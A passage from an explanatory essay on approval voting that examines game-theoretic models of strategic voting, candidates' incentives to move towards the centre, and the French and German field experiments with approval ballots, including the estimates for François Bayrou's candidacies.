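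When voters and candidates are placed on a line, m depends on how utility falls with distance. For a voter at −3 with candidates at −3, 0 and 3, M is worth one half if utility falls in proportion to distance, and three quarters if it falls with the square of distance. M is worth less than half only to voters who lose most of their utility in the first few steps away from their own position. For these voters a compromise is nearly as bad as a defeat, and a bitterly divided electorate plausibly has many of them.

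The two models differ because Laslier assumes that no two candidates have the same expected total. Either L or R must then be ahead of the other, and in his model even a tiny lead makes a tie between M and that candidate overwhelmingly more likely than a tie between M and the other. If L is ahead, right-wing voters mark M to stop L, however little they like M, and M wins with 55 percent. Myerson and Weber allow L and R to have equal expected totals, in which case the strength of voters' preferences matters.

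Real voters are somewhere between these cases. If m is 0.4 for everyone, right-wing voters will mark M once they think a close race between M and L is more than 1.5 times as likely as one between M and R. If m is 0.2, the close race with L must seem more than four times as likely. A poll with L at 46 percent and R at 44 probably does not convince many voters of that.

### Elections with an uncertain turnout

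Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, study three-candidate elections as Poisson games, in which the number of voters follows a Poisson distribution. Here too, each voter marks their second choice if its utility is above a threshold that depends on the polls.

In these games, M's failure doesn't require an exact tie between L and R. Suppose two candidates poll 40 percent each and a third polls 20. The third can tie one front-runner for first place only if both front-runners fall far short of 40 percent, since otherwise one of them would be ahead. So any tie for first involving the third candidate is close to a three-way tie, and neither front-runner is overwhelmingly more likely than the other to be the opponent. This is still true if one front-runner is a little ahead. If the camps are 46 and 44 percent and everyone in them values M at 0.4, M can therefore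 stay at 10 percent, although M would beat L by 54 to 46.

Durand and colleagues prove that if there is a Condorcet winner, at least one equilibrium under approval voting elects that candidate. They also simulate campaigns that start from random preferences and a random first poll, with some voters adjusting their ballots after each poll in response to current and past results. Where a Condorcet winner existed, approval voting elected that candidate in 99.96 percent of 10,000 runs. Plurality voting did so in 66.1 percent, because voters often settled on two front-runners other than the Condorcet winner. A rule that made everyone vote for exactly two candidates elected the Condorcet winner in 49.5 percent. Approval voting kept its advantage when some voters did not vote strategically.

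The 99.96 percent figure comes from simulated electorates that are not very like a country split into two camps. Their preferences are drawn evenly from all possible mixtures of the six ways to rank three candidates, and the value voters give their second choice is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two large camps that both rate the middle candidate below one half would hardly ever occur. One of the paper's formal guarantees requires those values to be symmetrical around one half, and in the example with M they are not.

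*Condorcet consistency of approval voting* (Núñez, 2010) gives an example of a Poisson game with an equilibrium in which a candidate loses even though more than half of the voters rank that candidate first.

Equilibria like this rely on overlapping ballots. If many voters approve the same two candidates, those candidates' totals rise and fall together, so one is unlikely to catch the other. Voters may then treat the race between the top and bottom candidates as the closest one and vote accordingly. Durand and colleagues searched their random electorates for this type of equilibrium. Among the electorates with a Condorcet winner, only 0.1 percent had such an equilibrium in which that candidate lost. Voters would also have to believe that the last-place candidate is the main threat to the leader, which would be a strange belief for voters who had seen a poll.

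Game theory is of little help here without some model of uncertainty. If a candidate is three votes ahead, no single voter can change the result, so any ballots that produce such a lead count as an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Stricter definitions of equilibrium do not reliably fix this. *Approval Voting: Three Examples* (De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier, 2005) gives an example in which sophisticated voters leave the Condorcet winner with no votes. Laslier and Sanver's survey *The basic approval voting game* reports that approval voting elects the Condorcet winner, when there is one, if no group of voters could do better by changing their ballots together. But such a stable outcome often does not exist.

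### Voters with only two classes

All of these difficulties come from voters who like some candidate less than their favorite but more than their least favorite. The difficulties disappear if each voter sorts the candidates into good and bad and doesn't care which of the good ones wins. Brams and Fishburn proved in 1978 that approval voting then always elects a Condorcet winner, and that no other single-ballot method without rankings always does.

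Under approval voting, a voter who sees each candidate as simply good or bad has only one sensible ballot, which marks all the good candidates and none of the bad ones. For any two candidates, Ann and Bob, voters who like both add one to each total, and voters who like neither add nothing. Ann's lead over Bob is therefore the number who like only Ann minus the number who like only Bob, which is also her margin in a two-way vote. So the candidate with the most marks wins or ties every two-way vote.

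Plurality voting can fail to elect the candidate who would beat each of the others one on one. Suppose that of 21 voters, one likes only Ann, ten like only Bob, and ten like Ann and Cat equally. Ann would beat either Bob or Cat one on one, and approval voting elects her with 11 approvals to 10 each for Bob and Cat. Under plurality voting, if two of the ten who like both Ann and Cat happen to vote for Cat and the other eight vote for Ann, Ann gets 9 votes and Bob wins with 10.

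By this theorem, if voters in the 60/40 electorate were indifferent among all candidates within a distance of 4, the candidate at 0, with 84 percent approval, would be the Condorcet winner. The candidate at −2 has a claim to win only because most of the larger camp cares about the difference between −2 and 0.

### Bullet voting and the harm to a favourite

Most voters have a favourite, and marking a second candidate can make that favourite lose. Suppose 55 voters rank the candidates L, M, R, and 45 rank them R, M, L. The 45 mark both R and M. If the 55 mark only L, L wins by 55 to 45. If 11 of them also mark M, M wins by 56 to 55, and those 11 have defeated their own favourite, who was also the majority's first choice.

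The obvious way to protect a favourite is bullet voting, which means approving only one candidate when more are allowed. In a 2022 article for the Sightline Institute, a Seattle think tank that prefers instant-runoff voting, Alan Durning argued that approval voting forces people to choose between helping their favourite and guarding against their least favourite. He also wrote that approving a second candidate halves the weight of the first approval, which is wrong. The favourite still gets a full vote against every unapproved candidate, but the voter gives up any say between the two they approved.

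Candidates have noticed the incentive. Tim Mahoney, the mayor of Fargo, North Dakota, predicted while running for re-election under approval voting in 2022 that every candidate would tell supporters to "just vote once because that has more power as a vote". This advice helps the candidate, but it helps the voter only if that candidate has a real chance of winning. Under the leader rule, a supporter of the third-placed candidate loses influence over the main race by voting for nobody else.

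Advocates answer that bullet voting, or marking only one name, is often the right choice and does no harm. In a comment under Durning's article, Clay Shentrup pointed to a St. Louis race where the three candidates had 69, 46 and 6 percent approval. Most voters marked one name, and the winner was still clearly the most popular candidate.

Shentrup also considers it a fault in instant-runoff voting that ranking a second choice can never hurt a voter's first choice. This view is more reasonable than it sounds, because M can win the 45/10/45 election only if some voters' support for M counts while their favourite is still in the race. A method that never counts support this way cannot elect a centrist with 10 percent of first choices.

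Estimates of how many candidates people mark are rough. A poll by FairVote, which campaigns for ranked ballots, suggested that 60 percent of voters in Fargo's seven-candidate mayoral race in 2022 marked only one. The average was 1.5, so the rest must have marked a little over two each. Durning puts the average at 1.6 in St. Louis's four-candidate mayoral primary in 2021 and at 1.1 in the city's council races. From the council average, he infers that at least 90 percent of voters marked only one candidate. The true share could be lower, because he divided the marks by all ballots cast, including those that left a race blank, which lowers the average.

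Durning asks how much moderating effect approval voting can have if most people mark only one name. That depends on which people do so. Suppose M is expected to win the 45/10/45 election, with L just ahead of R as the main challenger. Under the leader rule, all of L's and M's supporters, 55 percent of the electorate, mark only one name. M still wins because R's supporters also mark M.

There is some evidence that voters behave like this. In Felix Sargent's analysis of a St. Louis election, cited in the 2026 blog post, about 60 percent of the front-runners' supporters marked only their favourite, while more than 80 percent of the other candidates' supporters marked somebody else too. The leader rule does not strictly apply there, because the city's primary sends two candidates to a runoff, but voters whose favourite is trailing still seem to understand why a second mark is useful. In a divided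 electorate, the middle candidate depends on these voters. If R's supporters also mark only one name, M falls back to 10 percent.

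## Do candidates move towards the centre?

In the examples so far, the candidates and their positions were fixed. Real candidates can change their positions, and people decide whether to run partly based on how well they expect to do under the voting rule.

With two candidates, Black's theorem implies a pull towards the median voter, because each gains by moving closer until they meet there. The economist Harold Hotelling described the same pull in 1929 for shops on a street, and thought it led to too much sameness. Myerson (1999) points out in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* that this complaint may not apply to elections. Spreading shops out saves shoppers effort because they walk to the nearest one, but all voters get the same winner, so the electorate as a whole gains nothing when two candidates stand far apart.

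Under plurality voting, a third candidate gives candidates a reason to leave the median. If all three stand there, each gets a third of the vote. If one moves slightly to the right, that candidate wins the voters on that side and takes nearly half the vote, while the other two split the rest and get about a quarter each.

### Why approval voting removes that reward

Suppose the same three candidates stand at the median and voters use approval ballots. If one candidate moves to the right, slightly less than half of the voters prefer that candidate and approve no one else. The rest approve both of the other candidates, who are each approved by slightly more than half. The candidate who moved loses because the other two don't split their supporters' votes.

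If all three had shared any other position, any one of them could have won by moving to the median. So the median is the only position that all the candidates can share without one of them gaining by moving, however many there are. Weber points out more generally that median-voter results carry over to races with many candidates under approval voting but not under plurality voting.

The political scientist Gary Cox studied candidates' incentives under approval voting in 1985 and under a range of other rules in 1987. Myerson turns Cox's results into a single number. If there are only two policies, Left and Right, and every candidate supports Right, the number measures how many voters can prefer Left before a candidate gains by switching to Left.

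If five candidates all take a right-wing position under plurality voting, one of them gains by switching to the left once left-wing voters exceed 20 percent of the electorate. That candidate gets every left-wing vote, while the other four split the rest. With K candidates the threshold is 1/K. Under approval voting and Borda's points system, it is 50 percent for any number of candidates. If each voter instead votes against one candidate, five candidates can all ignore a left-wing group of up to 80 percent, because left-wing voters have to spread their negative votes over four right-wing candidates, while right-wing voters all vote against the one who switched.

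Myerson applies the same reasoning to public spending. Suppose the winner can either share out a budget worth one euro per voter or spend it on a public good worth three euros to each voter. Five candidates all promise the public good. Under plurality voting, one of them could instead promise four euros each to a quarter of the voters and win with 25 percent, while the others get about 19 percent each. Under approval voting, that candidate needs more than half of the voters, and the budget would give that many people less than two euros each, which is less than the public good is worth to them.

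Myerson also uses the threshold to explain a complaint about Brazil, that candidates build narrow personal followings. Voters for a party's list there name one candidate on it, and the most popular candidates take the party's seats. Myerson argues that approval ballots would push candidates towards the middle of their party.

These results assume that voters take every candidate equally seriously. Under plurality voting, voters often take only two candidates seriously, and with two candidates the plurality threshold is 50 percent, the same as under approval voting. Approval voting therefore changes candidates' incentives mainly when at least three of them have a real chance of winning.

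Voters must also be willing to mark several names. Cox (1990), in *Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives in Electoral Systems*, finds that candidates move closer together when voters have more votes and when voters must use all of them. Approval voting gives voters as many votes as there are candidates, but they may use just one if they choose. If everyone does that, the threshold falls back to 1/K.

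Candidates also don't always meet at the median. If voters have a fixed approval radius, a candidate's approval total doesn't depend on where the rivals stand, so the same positions are best for every candidate. The best position need not be near the median, as the earlier example of unequal camps showed. With two equal camps and a small radius, there is an equally good position in each camp, and some candidates could settle at each.

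### Several candidates at each end

Dellis and Oak study what happens when people also choose whether to run. In their model, candidates are citizens with their own views, and the winner always acts on those views because nobody would believe a promise to do otherwise. Running has a cost, and voters vote sincerely.

In their main example, a community elects someone to set a tax rate. A third of the voters want a rate below 40 percent, a third want 40 to 60 percent and a third want more, with voters spread evenly within each group. A voter's utility falls with the square of the distance between the rate that is set and the rate they prefer. Two possible candidates want a rate of 20 percent, two want 50 and two want 80.

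Under plurality voting, only one candidate would run at each end, because a second would split that side's vote. If those two candidates propose tax rates of 20 and 80 percent, a moderate who wants 50 percent will run and win. The moderate gets all voters between 35 and 65, who are 42 percent of the electorate, and the other two get 29 percent each. Two opposed candidates can keep moderates out only if their tax rates are no further apart than 30 and 70 percent.

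Under approval voting, a second candidate who wants 20 percent does that side no harm, since its voters can approve both. With two such candidates, the chance that the winner wants 20 percent rises from one half to two thirds, which is enough to justify the second candidate's cost of running. The other side responds in the same way, so four candidates run and tie, each approved by 50 percent of voters.

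Now a moderate considers entering the race. Suppose voters below 35 mark only the two low-tax candidates and voters above 65 mark only the two high-tax ones. Voters in between mark the moderate and the two candidates on their own side of 50. These ballots are all sincere. The moderate gets 42 percent and each of the other four still gets 50 percent, so the moderate stays out. Under Dellis and Oak's general condition, the two pairs could be almost as far apart as 10 and 90 percent.

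The moderate loses in this case because centrists also vote for a candidate at one end, while voters near the ends don't vote for the moderate. The same voting pattern would produce the same percentages with only one candidate at each end. Extra candidates matter more under a rule that makes everyone cast exactly two votes, because they take second votes that would otherwise go to the moderate, whereas approval voters don't have to cast a second vote.

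The result changes completely if voters fill in their ballots differently.

| How voters mark their ballots | Moderate | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Centrists also mark the nearer end, others mark only their own end | 42% | 50% |
| Everyone marks candidates who are above the average of the field | 100% | 45% |
| Everyone follows the leader rule, expecting a low-tax leader and a high-tax challenger | 71% | 50% or less |

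In this example, approval voting supports more polarisation than plurality voting only if ballots are like those in the first row, where centrists are generous and everybody else is strict. Such ballots are possible, but they are the least favourable case for the moderate. With the ballots in the other two rows, the four-candidate arrangement breaks down.

Dellis and Oak contradict Cox less directly than they may seem to, because they ask a different question. Cox looked for positions where all the candidates can stand together, while Dellis and Oak ask how far apart candidates can be without anyone wanting to join or leave the race. Approval voting allows both outcomes. In the tax example, a single moderate running unopposed is also stable under every rule they consider. Their result concerns the most polarised outcome that could last, which may not be the likely one. They also find that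 instant-runoff voting gives similar candidates no reason to run together and supports less polarisation than plurality voting.

### Can candidates promise something else?

In earlier work that assumed strategic voters, the same two economists found that approval voting is less polarising than plurality voting when candidates can commit only to their own favourite policy, and more polarising when they can commit to other policies.

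When candidates can't commit to a policy, voters under plurality voting may think a vote for a moderate is wasted. Centrist voters then choose between the two ends, and even candidates who want tax rates of 0 and 100 percent can keep a moderate out. Under approval voting, voters never gain by failing to approve their favourite. In the example, a moderate facing candidates at 0 and 100 percent is the favourite of 58 percent of voters and wins.

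When candidates can commit to positions, plurality voting makes the two sides converge. If one candidate stands at 20 and the other at 80, the first can move to 30 and win by 58 percent to 42. Under approval voting with two candidates at each end, the same move can fail because the candidate who stays at 20 still holds that side's voters. Suppose voters below 25 mark only the candidate at 20, those from 25 to 50 mark the candidates at 20 and 30, those from 50 to 55 mark everyone except the candidate at 20, and those above 55 mark only the two at 80. The candidate at 30 then gets 38 percent, and the other three get 50 percent each.

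Real politicians are somewhere between these extremes. Dellis and Oak assume that candidates can't commit, and defend this by citing a 2004 study of the US House of Representatives by Lee and colleagues. The assumption probably fits a candidate with a long voting record better than a newcomer.

### A candidate who gains by dividing voters

Candidates can also win support from one group by antagonising another. Barbaro (2025), in *Election methods and political polarization*, gives an example with three groups of voters, making up 34, 33.5 and 32.5 percent of the electorate. Each group has its own favourite, and all three have the same second choice. This candidate would beat every rival one on one, but under plurality voting the largest group's favourite wins, whom the other 66 percent like least.

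For the next election, Dana takes positions that please the largest group and alienate the other two. Dana is now the first choice of 34 percent and the last choice of 66 percent, and wins under plurality voting. Under approval voting, the effect of the change depends on how many candidates people mark. If everyone marks two, Dana's approval falls from 100 percent to 34 percent. If everyone marks one, the change helps Dana exactly as much as it does under plurality voting.

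Barbaro then compares rules in a simpler setting with three candidates and three groups of voters, none of which has a majority. At least one candidate is polarising, meaning that one large group ranks the candidate first and the other large group ranks the candidate last. Some electorates have two such candidates. The third group, a smaller one of moderates, may rank the three candidates in various ways. These variations give eight types of electorate. The table counts how often each rule stops a polarising candidate from winning.

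| Rule | Always | Depends on group sizes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Electing the Condorcet winner (one type has none) | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Borda's points | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Voting against one candidate | 8 | 0 | 0 |

In three of the eight types, a polarising candidate is the first choice of more than half the voters. A rule that stops that candidate from winning overrides a majority, so a higher score in this table isn't always a better result.

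The table has no row for approval voting because its results depend on how many candidates each voter marks. If everyone marks one name, it matches plurality voting. If everyone marks two of the three, it matches voting against one candidate. It can also do worse than plurality voting. Suppose 42 percent of voters rank the candidates Ann, Bob, Cat, another 35 percent rank them Bob, Cat, Ann, and the remaining 23 percent, the moderates, rank them Bob, Ann, Cat. Under plurality voting, Bob beats the polarising Ann by 58 percent to 42. If the two large groups mark only their favourites but the moderates mark both Bob and Ann, Ann wins by 65 to 58.

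In this example, the moderates' own votes defeat their favourite, as Barbaro acknowledges. Ann wins only if about 70 percent of them mark her. Moderates who followed the leader rule and expected Bob to lead would not mark her at all.

The earlier version of the study, Barbaro (2024), in *Electoral Methods and Political Polarization*, concludes that there is "little support" for optimism about approval voting as a brake on polarisation. The 2025 version concludes more cautiously that approval voting has no clear moderating effect in the model, and that a model with three candidates cannot represent the method adequately. The later conclusion seems fairer, because Barbaro's model leaves open how many candidates voters approve and so can't show whether approval voting would help in practice. The model also holds voters' rankings fixed when comparing voting rules, so any claim about how candidates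 would respond to those rules is inferred from who wins.

### Which voters are worth courting?

Ogren (2023), in *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, directly measures candidates' incentives to court different groups of voters. Ogren simulated electorates of 72 voters and, for each candidate, sorted the voters into 24 groups by how much they liked that candidate. The program then slightly raised or lowered one group's opinion of the candidate and recorded whether this changed whether the candidate won. The more often it did, the more valuable that group was to court, with the average value set at 1.

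With five candidates and sincere voters, plurality voting rewards candidates for appealing to people who already like them a lot. Voters who strongly oppose a candidate are worth almost nothing to that candidate, who has little reason to avoid annoying them. Those opponents are worth 0.31 under instant-runoff voting and 0.64 under a method that elects the Condorcet winner.

Under approval voting, candidates gain most by appealing to voters with a middling opinion of them, because these voters are deciding whether to approve them. Appealing to strong opponents also helps, though less. Strong opponents probably won't approve the candidate, but if they dislike the candidate a little less, they are less likely to approve rivals.

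Whether candidates move towards the centre depends on how people vote. Ogren assumes that sincere voters approve any candidate they rate at least 40 percent of the way from their average rating of the field to their rating of their favourite. If every voter approved only their favourite, candidates would have the same incentives as under plurality voting. When voters take polls into account, incentives differ much less between voting rules, mainly because candidates gain more from appealing to opposing voters under plurality and instant-runoff voting.

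Candidates can court voters who have a middling opinion of them without moving towards the centre. In a country with two camps, a left-wing candidate may get a middling rating from left-wing voters who prefer someone else on the left. Ogren makes a similar point about the United States, where many self-described moderates hold views that are not especially moderate. Even so, Ogren expects approval voting, especially with a runoff, to pull candidates towards the centre more strongly than instant-runoff voting would.

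The simulations measure how much a candidate gains by winning over each group of voters, but the candidates in them don't choose positions. The simulations also leave the polls unchanged when a group's opinion shifts, which probably understates how much candidates gain from pleasing their base under plurality voting.

### When even two candidates stay apart

Two candidates may have good reason to avoid the median if some voters can choose neither of them. Jones, Sirianni and Fu (2021), in *Polarization, Abstention, and the Median Voter Theorem*, model two candidates who each choose a position on a line from 0 to 1 to win as many votes as possible. Voters form two equal camps and can vote for either candidate, stay at home, or vote for extreme third parties. The probability of each choice depends on how close the candidates are to the voter.

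In a simplified version, two main candidates compete with extremists fixed at 0 and 1, and everyone votes for the nearest of the four. A main candidate who moves inward gains voters at the boundary with the other main candidate and loses voters at the boundary with the extremist. The candidate stops when voters are equally dense at both boundaries. The same condition determines a candidate's best position when voters have a fixed approval radius.

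If each camp has a standard deviation of 0.1, the two candidates meet at the median when the camps' peaks are less than about 0.31 apart. When the peaks are between about 0.31 and 0.39 apart, the candidates separate but stay between the peaks. Beyond about 0.39, each candidate stands further out than their camp's peak and is more extreme than its typical voter.

The candidates stay apart because they fear losing voters who are further from the centre than they are. A two-peaked distribution of voters would not be enough to keep them apart, since Black's theorem holds however divided the electorate is.

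Jones and colleagues also applied the fuller model to two sets of American data. In a 2017 opinion survey, the median voter was at about 0.42 and the candidates settled at 0.25 and 0.51. In data on Twitter users, which had two clearer peaks, the median was 0.57 and the candidates settled at 0.20 and 0.65. The researchers chose plausible-looking values for how readily people abstain or vote for third parties, rather than estimating them from actual votes. The exact positions therefore mean little, but the explanation for the gap between the candidates is believable.

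Approval ballots would weaken one of these two pressures. A voter near 0 could mark both the extremist and the nearer main candidate, so a main candidate who moved towards the centre would keep that vote. If all such voters did this, the two main candidates would again have reason to meet at the median. But voters who find both main candidates unacceptable would still mark neither. If the approval radius is small, a candidate who leaves a camp's peak for the empty middle still loses most of their approvals.

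## What have experiments with approval ballots found?

Most of the predictions so far depend on how many candidates people mark and how far from their own position a candidate can be and still get their approval. To study this, researchers in France and Germany have set up a second polling place beside the real one. After casting their official vote, people fill in an approval ballot listing the same candidates. The second vote does not affect who wins.

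### Beside the French polling stations

French presidential elections, much like Louisiana's elections, go to a top-two runoff if nobody gets a majority in the first round. The first approval experiment was held during the first round in April 2002, at one polling station in the village of Gy-les-Nonains and five in Orsay, a town near Paris with many universities and research centres. Laslier (2009) describes the method in *Lessons From In Situ Experiments during French Elections*. A week ahead, the researchers wrote to every registered voter to explain approval voting. On election day, they copied the official procedure, with their own booths and ballot boxes in the same room or the next one. Of the 3,346 people who voted, 2,597 also took part in the experiment. Participants approved an average of 3.15 of the 16 candidates, and 11 percent approved only one.

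Baujard and Igersheim (2010) report that experiment and their own from 2007 in *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting*. The 2007 experiment covered six polling stations in three towns, where 2,836 of 4,604 voters took part. Participants approved 2.23 of 12 candidates on average, and 26 percent approved only one, often Nicolas Sarkozy, the only candidate of the traditional right. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014) covers the 2012 experiment, in which 2,340 of 4,319 voters at five stations in three cities took part and approved about 2.6 of 10 candidates on average. For the 2017 election, *Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022) gives an average of 2.42 of 11.

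The centrist François Bayrou ran in 2002, 2007 and 2012. The table compares the official first-round result with the researchers' estimate of how the whole country would have voted on approval ballots.

| Year | Candidate | Official share | Approval share | Change of place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Jacques Chirac (right) | 19.9% | 36.7% | 1st to 1st |
| 2002 | Lionel Jospin (left) | 16.2% | 32.9% | 3rd to 2nd |
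| 2002 | François Bayrou (centre) | 6.8% | 27.1% | 4th to 3rd |
| 2002 | Jean-Marie Le Pen (far right) | 16.9% | 25.1% | 2nd to 4th |
| 2007 | Nicolas Sarkozy (right) | 31.2% | 35.9% | 1st to 3rd |
| 2007 | Ségolène Royal (left) | 25.9% | 41.6% | 2nd to 2nd |
| 2007 | François Bayrou (centre) | 18.8% | 42.8% | 3rd to 1st |
| 2007 | Jean-Marie Le Pen (far right) | 10.4% | 13.9% | 4th to 7th |
| 2012 | François Hollande (left) | 28.6% | 49.4% | 1st to 1st |
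| 2012 | Nicolas Sarkozy (right) | 27.2% | 40.5% | 2nd to 2nd |
| 2012 | François Bayrou (centre) | 9.1% | 39.2% | 5th to 3rd |
| 2012 | Marine Le Pen (far right) | 17.9% | 27.4% | 3rd to 5th |

Bayrou moved up and the far right moved down in every experiment. In 2002, Le Pen narrowly beat Jospin to a place in the runoff, which Chirac won with 82 percent of the vote. If approval ballots had chosen the two finalists, Chirac would have faced Jospin.

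But Bayrou comes first in only one of the three elections. In 2012 his approval rate is more than four times his official vote share and is still ten points behind Hollande's.

### Would Bayrou have won in 2007?

Bayrou would probably have won the 2007 French presidential election under approval voting, but the estimate is uncertain. He came second to Royal in Cigné and Louvigny, and finished a tenth of a point behind Sarkozy in Illkirch. He led overall because he did well in all three towns, with 1,340 approvals to 1,216 for Sarkozy and 1,176 for Royal. His official vote share in each town was also above his national average.

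To extend their results from six polling stations to the whole country, Baujard and Igersheim had to work out which approvals turn into official votes. Their model gives each candidate a number, called a lever. The chance that a voter who approved several candidates officially voted for a particular one is that candidate's lever divided by the sum of the levers of everyone the voter approved. In the data for Gy-les-Nonains in 2002, Chirac's lever is 1 and Bayrou's is 0.5, so under the model a person who approved only those two had a two-in-three chance of voting for Chirac.

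For 2007, the estimated lever is 1 for Sarkozy and 0.00465 for Bayrou, which implies that someone who approved both would have voted for Sarkozy more than 99 times in 100. That seems implausibly high, and a lower figure could easily erase a national lead of 1.2 points.

The ballots themselves give a better reason to take the result seriously. A middle candidate facing two equal camps needs roughly half of each camp, as the earlier models showed. In 2007, 48 percent of the people who approved Sarkozy also approved Bayrou, and so did 49 percent of those who approved Royal. Sarkozy and Royal shared far fewer supporters, with about a fifth of each one's approvers marking the other. (The people who approve Sarkozy include some whose favourite is Bayrou, so the share of Sarkozy's own voters who marked Bayrou was probably below 48 percent.)

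Bayrou had not always stood between left and right. Among the 364 valid ballots from Gy-les-Nonains in 2002, 34 percent of Chirac's approvers also marked Bayrou, but only 16 percent of Jospin's did. This is one small village, but voters there seem to have seen him as a politician of the moderate right. Between 2002 and 2007, he may have gained as much from becoming acceptable to the left as from the approval ballot.

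### Why he lost in 2012

By 2012 the researchers had a simpler way to correct for who took part. They asked participants how they had officially voted, and 1,294 gave a usable answer. Of these, 41 percent had voted for Hollande, who got 29 percent nationally, so each Hollande voter's ballot counted as about 0.7 of a ballot. This correction works if the participants who answered fill in approval ballots the same way as other people with the same official vote. That is hardest to believe for the far right, because only a small proportion of Jean-Marie Le Pen's voters had agreed to take part in 2002.

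About 9 of Bayrou's 39 points of approval came from his own voters. A third of the people who had voted for someone else also approved of him, which added the other 30. He would have needed approval from 44 percent of that group to match Hollande.

Baujard and colleagues presume that Bayrou was the Condorcet winner in both 2007 and 2012. If they are right, approval voting would have elected the Condorcet winner in 2007 but not in 2012. The most likely reason he would have lost in 2012 is that right-wing voters approved few candidates. People who voted for Sarkozy in the official election approved 2.07 candidates on average, so about one besides Sarkozy himself, and Marine Le Pen's voters approved 2.41. Voters for Mélenchon, who was to the left of Hollande, approved 3.30.

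Sarkozy's, Le Pen's and Bayrou's voters together made up 54 percent of the electorate. If all of them had preferred Bayrou to Hollande and approved him, he would have won. Under the leader rule, voters with that preference who expected Hollande to lead would have approved Bayrou. But it's not certain that Le Pen's supporters preferred Bayrou to Hollande, and participants had little reason to vote strategically because the experimental ballots didn't elect anyone.

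### Voters who tolerate the centrist often leave him out

The French studies also give some idea of how much people must like a candidate before they approve. In 2007, participants graded every candidate 0, 1 or 2 on the same sheet as their approval ballot. Of those who did not approve Bayrou, 42 percent gave him a 1. Of those who did not approve Jean-Marie Le Pen, 9 percent gave him a 1 and about 90 percent gave him a 0.

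From these percentages, roughly three in five of those who gave Bayrou the middle grade did not mark him on the approval ballot. Across all candidates, Baujard and Igersheim counted 5,231 cases in which a voter approved only the candidates they really liked, and 2,095 in which a voter also approved those they merely put up with. In the models' terms, most French voters seem to have a fairly short approval radius.

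The 2012 grades show the same pattern. Participants in Louvigny graded candidates −1, 0 or 1, and those in Saint-Etienne graded them 0, 1 or 2. After weighting, Bayrou averaged 0.11 to Hollande's 0.14 in Louvigny, and 0.92 to Hollande's 0.94 in Saint-Etienne. With approval ballots he was ten points behind. Voters who mildly support a candidate can give the middle grade on a three-grade scale, but on an approval ballot they have to either approve the candidate or not. More of Bayrou's mild supporters seem to have withheld approval than given it.

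### Inclusive and exclusive candidates

Baujard and colleagues explain the changes in ranking by distinguishing two kinds of candidate. An *exclusive* candidate has devoted supporters in one part of the electorate and is rejected by the rest. Many people like an *inclusive* candidate, though often not enough to choose that candidate when they have only one vote.

| Candidate in 2012 | Average number of approvals by their own official voters | Share of other people who approved them |
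|---|---|---|
| Bayrou (centre) | 2.52 | 33% |
| Mélenchon (left of Hollande) | 3.30 | 31% |
| Hollande (left) | 2.77 | 30% |
| Joly (Green) | 3.27 | 25% |
| Sarkozy (right) | 2.07 | 19% |
| Marine Le Pen (far right) | 2.41 | 12% |

Approval ballots favour inclusive candidates almost by definition, since a candidate counts as inclusive partly because voters outside their base approve of them. The grades are better evidence because they record how strongly people felt. About half of participants gave Sarkozy and Le Pen the lowest grades. Both candidates got few middling grades and more high ones. Bayrou, Hollande and Mélenchon got fewer of the lowest grades and plenty of middling ones.

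Of these three inclusive candidates, only Bayrou is a centrist. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who led the alternative left, was approved by 39.1 percent of the weighted participants, practically the same as Bayrou's 39.2. Mélenchon's official vote was slightly larger, so Bayrou gained slightly more from the change of ballot. Eva Joly of the Greens went from 2.3 percent of the official vote to 26.7 percent approval. The French ballots are much stronger evidence that approval voting rewards broadly accepted candidates than that it rewards centrists.

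### Two towns in Germany

*Approval Voting in Germany*, by Alós-Ferrer and Granić, describes an experiment in the town of Messel during the Hesse state election of 27 January 2008. Voters in Hesse cast two votes, one for a local candidate and one for a party list, so the researchers provided two approval ballots. Of the 1,909 people who voted in person, 967 took part. On average, they approved 1.86 of the 8 candidates and 2.25 of the 17 parties.

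The centre-left SPD's candidate still won, with 58.0 percent approval compared with 45.9 percent of the official vote, and the conservative CDU's candidate again came second, with 41.8 percent compared with 37.9. Gains were much larger for the Green candidate, who rose from 4.5 percent to 31.4 and took third place, and for the liberal FDP's candidate, who rose from 6.0 to 30.3. The two far-right candidates got 3.9 and 2.8 percent approval. On the party ballot, the far-right parties fell behind several small parties with milder aims, such as the Animal Protection Party, which rose from 0.8 percent to 9.6.

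Alós-Ferrer and Granić think official voting makes large parties look larger than they are, because someone who likes the Greens and the SPD about equally will choose the SPD to avoid wasting a vote. In *Two field experiments on Approval Voting in Germany*, they suggest that some recurring features of a country's politics may partly result from its voting method. But the Messel experiment compared the half of voters who took part with everyone who voted in person, so some of the difference between the approval and official results may come from who volunteered.

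The second experiment took place in Konstanz during the federal election of September 2009, with 1,431 of 2,879 in-person voters participating. According to *The German approval-voting studies 2008-2009*, a summary on an advocacy website, participants approved 2.56 parties on average. The Greens came third in the official count with 20.1 percent but first on approvals with 58.1 percent, ahead of the SPD with 47.4 percent and the CDU with 41.5 percent. Konstanz is a university town, so these results are weak evidence about Germany as a whole.

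It is hard to say whether any of this helped "the middle". Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2015), in *Political Space Representations with Approval Data*, used the ballots from both towns to work out which parties voters saw as similar. They could not place the parties on a left-right line, or even on a two-dimensional map, without losing too much information. The Greens and the FDP gained in Messel probably because each was an acceptable second choice for supporters of a large party. A party can be an acceptable second choice without standing between the two largest parties.

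### When the ballots don't count

Ballots in these experiments don't affect who wins. In a real approval election, a Sarkozy voter who approves Bayrou might help Bayrou beat Sarkozy, but in the experiment this voter has already cast an official vote for Sarkozy next door. Laslier lists this among the main weaknesses of the experimental method, and reports that one participant told the researchers approval voting was meant "to give voice to the small candidates". Someone who thinks this may well approve a Green or two as a friendly gesture. Real approval elections would probably have more ballots with only one name approved, and perhaps more strategic ballots.

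Researchers can give participants in laboratory elections a stake in the result by paying them according to who wins. In *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, Blais, Laslier and colleagues ran elections in which participants had single-peaked preferences, the condition Black's theorem requires. They compared one-round plurality voting, a two-round system, the single transferable vote (which is instant-runoff voting when there is one winner) and approval voting.

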